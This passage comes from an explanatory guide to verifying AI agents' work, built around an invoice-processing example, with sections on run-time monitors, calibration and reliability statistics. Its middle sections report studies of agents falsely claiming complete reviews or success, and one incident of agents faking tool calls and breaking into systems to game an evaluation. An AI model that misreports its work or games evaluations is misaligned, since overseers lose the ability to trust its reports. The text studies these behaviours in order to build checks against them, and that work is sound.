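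If these figures are right, the drone will stop before the wall whatever the neural network does. Engineers can analyse the monitor, the switch and the simple controller by conventional methods, and they don't need to understand the network or estimate how often it fails.

The guarantee depends on the figures being accurate. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop, plus the 3 metres of margin, so a switch at 13 metres may come too late. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the drone completes its job.

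The company follows the same principle when it holds payments to a recently changed bank account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. An ordinary program overrides the agent and puts the payment into a safe state. This works because most payments can wait a day. Simplex is much harder to apply where stopping is dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight, because the fallback has to keep operating the machine.

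### Monitors for perception systems

The drone's monitor also needs an accurate distance to the wall. If a neural network supplies that distance and fails to detect a glass wall, the monitor will calculate that there is plenty of room. Both controllers then use the same wrong distance, so the trusted one gives no protection.

Many perception monitors try to prevent this by detecting unfamiliar inputs, meaning images unlike those in the network's training data. This is not the same as detecting errors. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly, such as an ordinary car in an unusual colour, and it can fail on a familiar kind of image, such as a pedestrian at dusk. Invented figures show how much difference this can make:

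| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 9,310 | 400 | 9,710 |
| Network wrong | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The network is ten times as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar image, but a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others would catch only 100 of the 290 errors (34%), and 400 of its 500 alarms would be unnecessary. A monitor that caught 200 errors with 200 false alarms would be better on both counts, although it would score worse in a test of how well it recognises unfamiliar images. The test therefore has to measure how well the monitor detects the network's actual errors.

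Guérin and colleagues proposed three measures in 2022 that compare the whole system with and without its monitor:

- Safety gain is the reduction in harm that the monitor achieves.
- Residual hazard is the avoidable harm that remains with the monitor in place.
- Availability cost is the useful performance lost because of the monitor's interventions.

If every error in the example did the same harm, and the fallback always prevented it, the perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have a safety gain of 100 errors, a residual hazard of 190 errors and an availability cost of 400 unnecessary interventions. But missing a pedestrian is far worse than mistaking a van for a lorry, so the measures should weight errors by their consequences. An alarm that comes too late for the car to brake adds nothing to the safety gain, however accurate it is.

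Residual hazard is the figure to compare with the tolerated rate. All three measures depend on driving conditions, so a daytime result doesn't carry over to night driving.

Run-time checks can also reduce the availability of software agents. Iyengar analysed a coding agent whose fixes were monitored by a language model that estimated whether each one was right. With a single attempt per problem, withholding every fix rated below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the monitor blocked almost a quarter of the right fixes. This might be acceptable if a programmer took over the blocked problems, but these percentages don't show how many wrong fixes the monitor stopped. When the agent could make several attempts, a stricter threshold became worthwhile, because another right fix could replace a blocked one. The company therefore has to choose the threshold together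 with the number of attempts and the fallback.

### Choosing a check for the task

The strongest check depends on what evidence the task provides:

| Task | Strongest available check | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a mathematical statement | Proof checker | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Writing a small program with precise requirements | Proof checker, with tests of the specification | Missing requirements, and inputs that violate the preconditions |
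| Changing a large software system | Tests, with separate tests to measure false acceptance | Untested inputs, and right changes that the tests reject |
| Calculating in explicit steps | Computer algebra check of each equation | Misread problems, wrong methods and errors in words |
| Entering invoices | Comparison with the purchase order and printed total | Wrong cost centres, missing deductions and invoices without an order |
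| Controlling a machine that can stop safely | Simplex arrangement | False measurements, and conditions outside the braking calculation |
| Recognising objects from a camera | Independent sensor, or a monitor tested on the network's own errors | Errors that both sensors share, and familiar images that the network gets wrong |
| Writing replies to suppliers | Program for fixed facts and rules, with people judging a sample | Tone, relevance and misunderstandings that the judges share |

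## Whether the system's own reports and confidence count as evidence

When the invoice agent finishes a batch, it may write: "I compared all 500 entries with their purchase orders. They are correct, and I am 90% sure of each one." This report costs nothing, so the company may be tempted to accept it instead of paying for independent checks. It makes three claims, and each needs a different test:

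| Statement | What it is | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "I compared all 500 entries" | Report of work done | Compare it with a record of what the agent did |
| "They are correct" | Claim of correctness | Compare the entries with right answers from another source |
| "I am 90% sure of each one" | Confidence estimate | Collect many entries rated 90% and count how many are right |

Whether an agent checked its entries, whether they are correct, and whether its confidence rating is accurate are separate questions. The agent might look up every purchase order and still miss an error, or skip half of them and happen to make no errors. A single wrong entry doesn't refute a 90% confidence rating, because about one in ten entries with that rating should be wrong if the rating is accurate.

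### Reports of work done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misreport their work. Its five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check for payments software, a review of mathematical proofs and work planning for a software team. In each task, an agent reviews 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page report. The prompts ask the agent to describe what its review covered and do not pressure it to hide anything.

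Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. A program searched the record of each run for the contents of every file. It counted a file as read if the agent, or a subagent it had delegated work to, received at least one line that appeared in no other file.

This rule is very lenient. Among the runs that passed it for every file, 17.8% had covered less than half of the lines. An agent that read one line of each file and claimed a complete review would not count as overclaiming. Even so, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file completely unread. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how the reports from these runs described their coverage:

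| Coverage and report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, with a false claim of a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, with the gap left out | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, with the gap admitted | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Every file read, by the lenient rule | 366 | | 32.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't disclose that the review was incomplete. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports, with rates from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them.

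Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The unread lines caused this, not the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

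The division into false claims, omissions and admissions depends on the model judge. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still misread a phrase the same way every time. The 67.9% doesn't depend on the judge.

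Misleading reports were less common when subagents shared the reading. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, agents that had to delegate reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9% for agents that could not delegate. The reviews that remained incomplete were misleading more often (93.8% compared with 80.7%), and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. However, far fewer reviews remained incomplete, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%, which is an improvement for someone who has to rely on the reports.

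These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. An agent that enters one invoice at a time has less to skip, so the results are more relevant if the company asks it to review a whole month's entries.

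### False reports in everyday use

The problem occurs in real projects as well as test tasks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by coding agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They caution that this is not an estimate for all such reports.

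The study also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Over two thirds overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had done some real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. A record of an action therefore supports a report only if it covers the right object and version, under the conditions described in the report.

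Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to analyse 20,574 coding sessions. The model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and in 22.58% of these the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. The percentage is a share of objections, not sessions, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

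The share of inaccurate reports among the episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026. Objections of all kinds became rarer per turn, so this growth doesn't show that inaccurate reports became more common. The increase was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and command-line agents separately.

Agents corrected themselves in 2.99% of the episodes with a visible resolution, while 91.49% of resolutions came after the developer objected. The study includes only problems that a developer raised, so the 2.99% leaves out errors that an agent fixed beforehand and is not a correction rate.

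AI companies also acknowledge the problem in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

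### Checking a report against the record

The invoice company can have an ordinary program count the purchase orders that the agent retrieved. If the log shows 463, the agent's claim that it compared all 500 is false, even if every entry is right. If the log shows 500, the agent received the data but may not have used it. For a step as simple as comparing two totals, the program can do the comparison and write that part of the report.

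Reports in free text are harder to check. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim from a report and look for evidence in the record. In a test on 2,356 claims, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones and about 2% of the faithful ones. The same model caught only 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them. FaithDetector may do less well elsewhere, because its instructions came from a study of the same collection of coding sessions used in the test. It also missed 13% of the unfaithful claims, which makes it unsuitable as the only check on a claim that triggers a payment.

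All of this assumes that the log is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Software outside the agent's control therefore has to write the log, and the agent must not have permission to change it.

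### Claims that the result is right

When an agent says its own entry is correct, it is acting as a checker. The company can test it like any other checker, with the entry in the same place in the conversation as in normal use.

A detailed justification doesn't make the verdict more reliable. In a follow-up to OverclaimBench's proof review, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to review. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was written. They don't report how often this happened, but the invoice agent could make a similar mistake by confirming a supplier's usual price when the invoice shows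 a different one.

An AI system may also claim that its work is correct after running tests that cover too little. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, with a few example cases for testing. In 11 runs, the finished product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases. On hidden cases covering the rest of the requirements, these products averaged 9.9. A coding agent could therefore truthfully report that its tests had passed but be wrong to say that the product worked.

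### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate right cases from wrong ones. The AUROC measures discrimination, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation.

Suppose the agent gives these ratings to ten invoices:

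| Invoice | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Entry is | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The average confidence is 96%, but only 70% of the entries are right, so the calibration is poor. A clerk who took the ratings literally would expect fewer than one wrong entry and get three. However, the ranking is very good. The right entry has the higher rating in 20 of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong entry, so the AUROC is 0.95. If the company releases the six highest-rated entries and sends the other four to a clerk, the clerk's review catches all three errors.

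Another agent might rate all ten entries at 70%. It would be perfectly calibrated on this batch, but the company couldn't use its ratings to choose which entries to check.

Poor calibration is also much easier to fix than poor discrimination. The company can record how often entries with each rating were right, and convert new ratings accordingly. A conversion that keeps the ratings in the same order can't improve discrimination, because it adds no information about which entries are wrong.

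### How confident agents are and how often they succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared confidence with results on 100 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model as the one doing the work estimated the chance of success. It did this before the work started, or afterwards with the finished change in view. In another version of the later review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets:

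| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All the average estimates were far too high. Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but when it reviewed the finished work, it estimated an average chance of success of 77%.

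For all three models, estimates made before the work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one example, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began because it doubted that anyone could find the exact setting required. After seeing a tidy change, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the change failed.

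The difference may be due to chance. None of the individual comparisons is statistically significant. If the timing made no difference, all three models would still agree on a direction a quarter of the time. It's safer to conclude that seeing the finished work gave these reviewers little help.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success and improved calibration for every model. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks (11 and 12 percentage points), so the bug search made it more pessimistic without showing which tasks had failed. The search reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while adjusting its ordinary estimates to match the actual results reduced the error to 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed tasks, which would mean the search found something useful, but those differences could also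 be chance. The bug search cost about twice as much per task ($0.52 compared with $0.23).

Falling confidence during the work was no better as a warning. When agents made estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. It fell by similar amounts whether the task later succeeded or failed. If the company escalated every task on which confidence fell, it would have to review nearly all of Claude's tasks.

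Agreement between the models didn't help either. Before the work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks (counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success), but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Newer models have replaced all three, and the study covers only programming, so the exact figures may not apply to the invoice agent. They are still a good reason to measure how well the agent's ratings separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones before using those ratings.

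### Confidence and stability in data analysis

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, even afterwards. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether an agent's conclusions were stable. They had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 data sets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

For each data set, the researchers ran the agent 100 times with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renamed columns, irrelevant extra data or a sentence suggesting that the answer was yes. In another 100 runs, they also shuffled the values in every column, which removed any real relationship. If the agent's yes is trustworthy, it should still answer yes after the irrelevant changes but not when the data are shuffled.

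On six of the 11 data sets, a single run might have given a yes that the runs as a whole didn't support. For data on Californian schools, the answers averaged 55.8, but they varied widely and overlapped too much with those from shuffled data to support a yes. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

The company can test whether the agent's entries are stable without knowing the right answers. For example, it could give the agent the same scan under different file names, or with a note claiming that the quantity is probably 21. If the entry changes, that is a clear warning, and a 95% confidence rating on any one run is weak evidence that the entry is correct. A stable entry can still be wrong, since an agent can make the same mistake every time.

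### Setting an escalation threshold

If the agent's confidence ratings distinguish correct entries from wrong ones well, the company can release entries above a certain confidence and send the rest to a clerk. To choose that threshold, it takes a sample of entries with known right answers and calculates what share would be released at each possible threshold. It then plots the error rate among the released entries against that share.

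In the invented month, the mechanism sent 60 entries to the clerk and left 64 wrong entries among the 9,940 it released. The clerk can take 440 more, and makes mistakes on 2% of them. The company might find this (the figures are invented):

| Escalate below | Share released | Error rate among released entries | Wrong entries released | Clerk's mistakes | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 99.4% | 0.64% | 64 | 1 | 65 |
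| 80% | 98.4% | 0.51% | 50 | 3 | 53 |
| 90% | 96.9% | 0.39% | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 0.34% | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 20 | 41 | 61 |

Thresholds of 90% and 95% both keep the total below 50 and stay within the clerk's capacity. The company might choose 90%, which leaves room for another 190 entries in a bad month. A threshold of 99% gives the lowest error rate among released entries, but the clerk would have to check 2,060 entries and introduce more errors than the extra checks remove.

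The agent's ratings don't have to be calibrated for this to work, because the company uses the 90% only as a cut-off and measures the actual error rate from the results. The company has to test the chosen threshold on a new sample, because the threshold that looks best on the curve often does so partly by luck. It also has to redraw the curve whenever the agent's model or prompt changes.

However, the system's confidence ratings must separate wrong entries from right ones well. The 90% threshold sends 250 extra entries to the clerk and catches 26 of the 64 errors. If the company picked 250 entries at random, it would catch one or two errors, and the clerk would add five mistakes. The highest AUROC that Kaddour and colleagues measured for a single estimate made before or after the work was 0.64. At that level, the company would catch about five errors if the ratings of right and wrong entries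 follow bell curves of equal width, and the clerk's five mistakes would cancel out the gain.

Even with good discrimination, a confidence threshold can't catch errors the agent is sure about, so the hold on payments to recently changed bank accounts should apply however confident the agent is.

### Admissions of failure

The case for using self-reports as evidence is strongest when they admit failure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports by coding agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted claims of completion in nine reports, but contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

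This makes sense if training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, since such training would give little reward for inventing a failure. But the sample is small. Even if all 52 other reports had been admissions, up to about 6% of admissions could be false without one showing up in the study. OverclaimBench can't show how often admissions are false because it counts them only among incomplete reviews and so misses any false admission made after a complete one.

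An agent's admission of a problem is useful evidence, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that the work is sound. In OverclaimBench, 68% of all reviews were incomplete, and the figure was still 63% after excluding the 152 reviews in which the system admitted this. The invoice company can reasonably send every entry with an admitted problem to the clerk, as long as it counts how many turn out to be right. It shouldn't skip a check because the agent has reported no problems.

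Some training is meant to make models admit failure more often. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. They might have done worse without the training, and admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to skipping part of a feasible one. Still, the result shows that such training can't yet replace checking the record.

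Confession training takes the idea further by having the model give a separate account, after finishing a task, of any shortcuts it took or instructions it broke. Training rewards this confession only for its accuracy, so admitting a skipped file doesn't lower the model's score for the task. To judge accuracy, the grader needs the full record of the work as well as the final answer. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector of false claims may teach agents to evade it, and that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out. For example, an agent that skipped 37 of 500 purchase orders could report that it "may not have checked everything", which avoids a false claim but is almost useless.

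The company can test confessions the same way it tests a checker. It takes batches where the log shows which steps the agent skipped, then measures what share of the skipped steps the agent confesses and what share of its confessions are false. If the agent confesses 30 of the 37 skipped lookups, a clerk can deal with those 30, but the company still needs the log to find the other seven.

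## How many trials are needed and what testing cannot show

A company that scores the agent's entries against independently established answers must also decide how many to score. A small sample without errors is weak evidence that the system is accurate enough. For example, a system that gets 1% of invoices wrong, twice the company's limit, has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 randomly chosen invoices.

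### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every invoice has the same chance u of leaving the system wrong, and an error on one invoice doesn't make an error on another more likely. The chance that n invoices are all right is then

(1 − u)^n

If the residual error rate were at the limit of 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly drawn invoices would be 0.995^n. This chance drops below 5% at n = 598, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) rounded up. So if 598 randomly drawn invoices go through without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the residual error rate is below 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same number, 600.

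The 95% means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. The chance that a system that passes is adequate isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be adequate before the test.

Each error in the sample raises the number of trials needed:

| Errors found | Approximate number of trials needed to show a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|
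| 0 | 598 |
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1,550 |
| 8 | 2,890 |

The company has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 598 trials but extends the sample to 950 after finding one error, a system exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The same calculation works for the handled rate. With a corruption rate of 0.2%, the company needs a handled rate above 92.3%. The chance of handling n errors in a row at that rate is 0.923^n, which drops below 5% at n = 38. The agent gets 4% of invoices wrong at first, so the company needs about 950 invoices to collect 38 errors, and the mechanism has to handle all 38. If it fails on one, the company needs 60 errors, or about 1,500 invoices.

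That result alone isn't enough, because the 92.3% figure holds only if the corruption rate is at most 0.2%. Showing this takes another 1,497 invoices that were right at first, and self-correction must spoil none of them. Testing the residual error rate directly is a simpler way to judge adequacy. The separate rates are more useful for finding out what to fix.

### Why an adequate system can fail the test

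Even if a system meets the limit, the company may have little chance of proving it. Suppose the true residual error rate is 0.38%, as with the three correlated checks in the earlier example. The company should expect about eight errors in 2,000 trials. With eight errors, the upper 95% bound is 0.72%, so the company can't rule out a rate well above its limit.

To pass with 2,000 trials, a system can make at most four errors. The chance of this depends heavily on how far its true rate is below the limit:

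| True residual error rate | Chance of passing with 2,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 29% |
| 0.38% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 3% |

If the system's true rate is 0.38%, a test needs between 9,000 and 10,000 trials to have an even chance of showing that the system meets the 0.5% limit, and about 20,000 to have a four-in-five chance. If a clerk needs six minutes to establish the correct entry for each trial, 9,500 trials take 950 hours. It may be less work to improve the system until its true rate is 0.1%, where 2,000 trials are nearly always enough.

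A system can therefore fail the test either because it makes too many errors or because there is too little evidence to show that it doesn't. If it makes 20 errors in 2,000 trials, it is almost certainly over the limit. If it makes eight, the evidence is insufficient, and the company should test more invoices or escalate more of them in the meantime.

### Rare and severe failures

Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million invoices takes about three million trials without one. At 10,000 invoices a month, that is 25 years of work. The company's limit of one payment to a thief's account in ten years, or one in 1.2 million invoices, is slightly stricter and would take 30 years to test.

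The company can reduce this number by testing only cases where the failure could happen. If one forged change of bank details arrives each month, the mechanism has to stop 119 out of 120. Showing this takes about 360 planted forgeries, all of them stopped, and a tester could plant that many in a few weeks. However, the result then also assumes that real forgeries are no harder to catch than planted ones and that they arrive no more than once a month.

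Engineers faced this problem long before language models, and the best-known arguments, from 1993, concern software on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that tests can rarely use more than ten. A single observed failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

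Testing can still take too long if we fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

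Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. A system with one input a day could meet the same requirement after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The company could run old invoices through the invoice agent much faster than new ones arrive, but Butler and Finelli point out that the tester also has to determine whether each answer is right. Checking three million invoices at six minutes each would take clerks 300,000 hours.

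Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after watching a system work perfectly. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the chance of no failure during a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. If the invoice agent goes a year without paying a thief, it has a 1 in 11 chance of going another ten years without paying one.

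The observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but needs grounds for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider several. A good record for the development method gives limited support, because ten successful products out of ten would suggest only a 92% chance that the next one succeeds. Experience with similar products is hard to use because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest improvement from combining these sources.

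Neither paper shows that highly reliable software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that reportedly had less than three minutes of downtime a year. But it is hard to know before use whether a new system will do as well.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply to these arguments is that an assessor usually knows something about the system before testing it. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate is thought to be before the test, and updates it with the results. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior for which the assessor has no evidence.

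In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior for which there is strong evidence, such as successful operation elsewhere or a detailed analysis of the code, and doesn't have to invent the rest (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). Many priors fit this partial description. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test, and the assessor reports that conclusion.

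Suppose the company has grounds to be 90% confident that the agent's residual error rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to show that it is below 0.5%. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 0.5%. If a is the prior confidence, t the target rate (0.1%) and b the rate to be ruled out (0.5%), the confidence after n trials without an error is at least

a(1 − t)^n / (a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n)

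The number of faultless trials needed to reach 95% depends strongly on the prior confidence. In the last column, the target is one in ten million and the rate to be ruled out is one in a million:

| Prior confidence that the system meets the target | Trials to show a rate below 0.5% | Trials to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 734 | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 389 | 1.7 million |
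| 90% | 187 | 830,000 |
| 94% | 49 | 210,000 |

For the ordinary limit, good prior evidence can cut the number of trials from 598 to 187. For the rare failure, even 90% prior confidence still requires almost seven years of operation without a failure. The amount of testing becomes manageable only if the company is already nearly 95% confident, in which case the test adds little. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's view that at very low failure rates, most of the confidence must come from sources other than the test.

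The method is also conservative only given its assumptions, so if the company has no real grounds for the 90%, the result is just as unfounded.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a hypothetical monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They calculate how many faultless decisions the monitor must make after a single failure to restore 95% confidence.

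Suppose the failure comes after about 900 billion faultless decisions. If the assessor knows which type of failure it was, and can justify a minimum rate for each type, the system needs about ten trillion more faultless decisions. An assessor whose records don't show the type would calculate about a thousandth as many. Less detailed records therefore make the system look better, even though the method is designed to be cautious.

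If the assessor knows the type of error but can't justify a minimum rate for each type, no number of successes after an error can show that the monitor is adequate. The prior still allows that an adequate monitor would never make this type of error, in which case a single one proves the monitor inadequate. For an AI system that makes occasional errors, the assessor therefore has to justify a lowest plausible failure rate as well as a highest one.

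The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent. When the 2026 paper allows for some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as faultless decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean only that conditions were easy throughout, for example if the car met the same light traffic every day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some scenarios a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few.

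*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to language models. It calculates the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, using a range of priors and reporting the range of conclusions. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. According to the paper, agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools need a different approach. The invoice agent may be such a case, because an entry it makes today can affect how it handles a duplicate tomorrow.

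### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the company can tell which outputs are wrong. But the grader (the person, program or model that scores the test) can miss errors too. If it finds 60% of them, raises no false alarms and reports an error rate of 0.4%, the true rate is 0.4% / 0.6, or about 0.67%. The system would then exceed the company's limit despite appearing to meet it.

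If the grader also raises false alarms, the correction needs both of its rates. Let r be the reported error rate, s the share of wrong outputs that the grader marks wrong, and f the share of right outputs that it marks wrong. The true error rate is then

u = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is a form of the correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate s and f the way the company tested its checker, by comparing the grader's verdicts with people's labels on the same outputs. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in s and f as well as in r. They start with about ten right and ten wrong labelled outputs, then label more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

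At low error rates, false alarms cause the most trouble. In the example above, with a reported rate of 0.4%, the estimated true rate is 0.67% if f is zero, 0.50% if f is 0.1%, and zero if f is 0.4%. Showing that f is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct outputs without a false alarm, five times the 598 trials needed to show directly that the error rate is within the limit. The company can avoid this by having a clerk recheck every output that the grader marks wrong, which would be about 40 in a test on 10,000 invoices. Rechecking removes the false alarms and leaves only s uncertain.

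Estimating s still requires many known errors. If the grader finds 48 of 80, the estimate is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be between 49% and 70%. A reported error rate of 0.4% would then correspond to a true rate between 0.57% and 0.82%, before allowing for chance in the test sample.

The known errors must also be ones that survived self-correction. Most of the agent's initial errors are easier to notice, so the company would overestimate s if it used them.

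Reusing the grader's rates for another system is risky for the same reason. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions. One grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. It scored 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means no ability and 1 means perfect grading. On these questions, a correction that used the same grader rates for both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence.

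### What breaks the link between test and use

Even with perfect grading, the result applies only if the test resembles the system's actual work.

Trials must be independent. Running 100 invoices six times each gives 600 trials, but if the agent always fails on a certain layout and none of the 100 has it, the repeats won't reveal the problem. The agent can also make the same error on different invoices from one supplier. Suppose the company tests 20 invoices from each of 100 suppliers, and errors on invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.1. The standard adjustment for grouped samples divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the 2,000 invoices provide about as much information as 690 independent ones.

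The company can allow for this by treating each supplier as a unit when it calculates the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the equivalent for reviews of scientific papers. It repeatedly draws whole papers at random, with all their reviews, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies.

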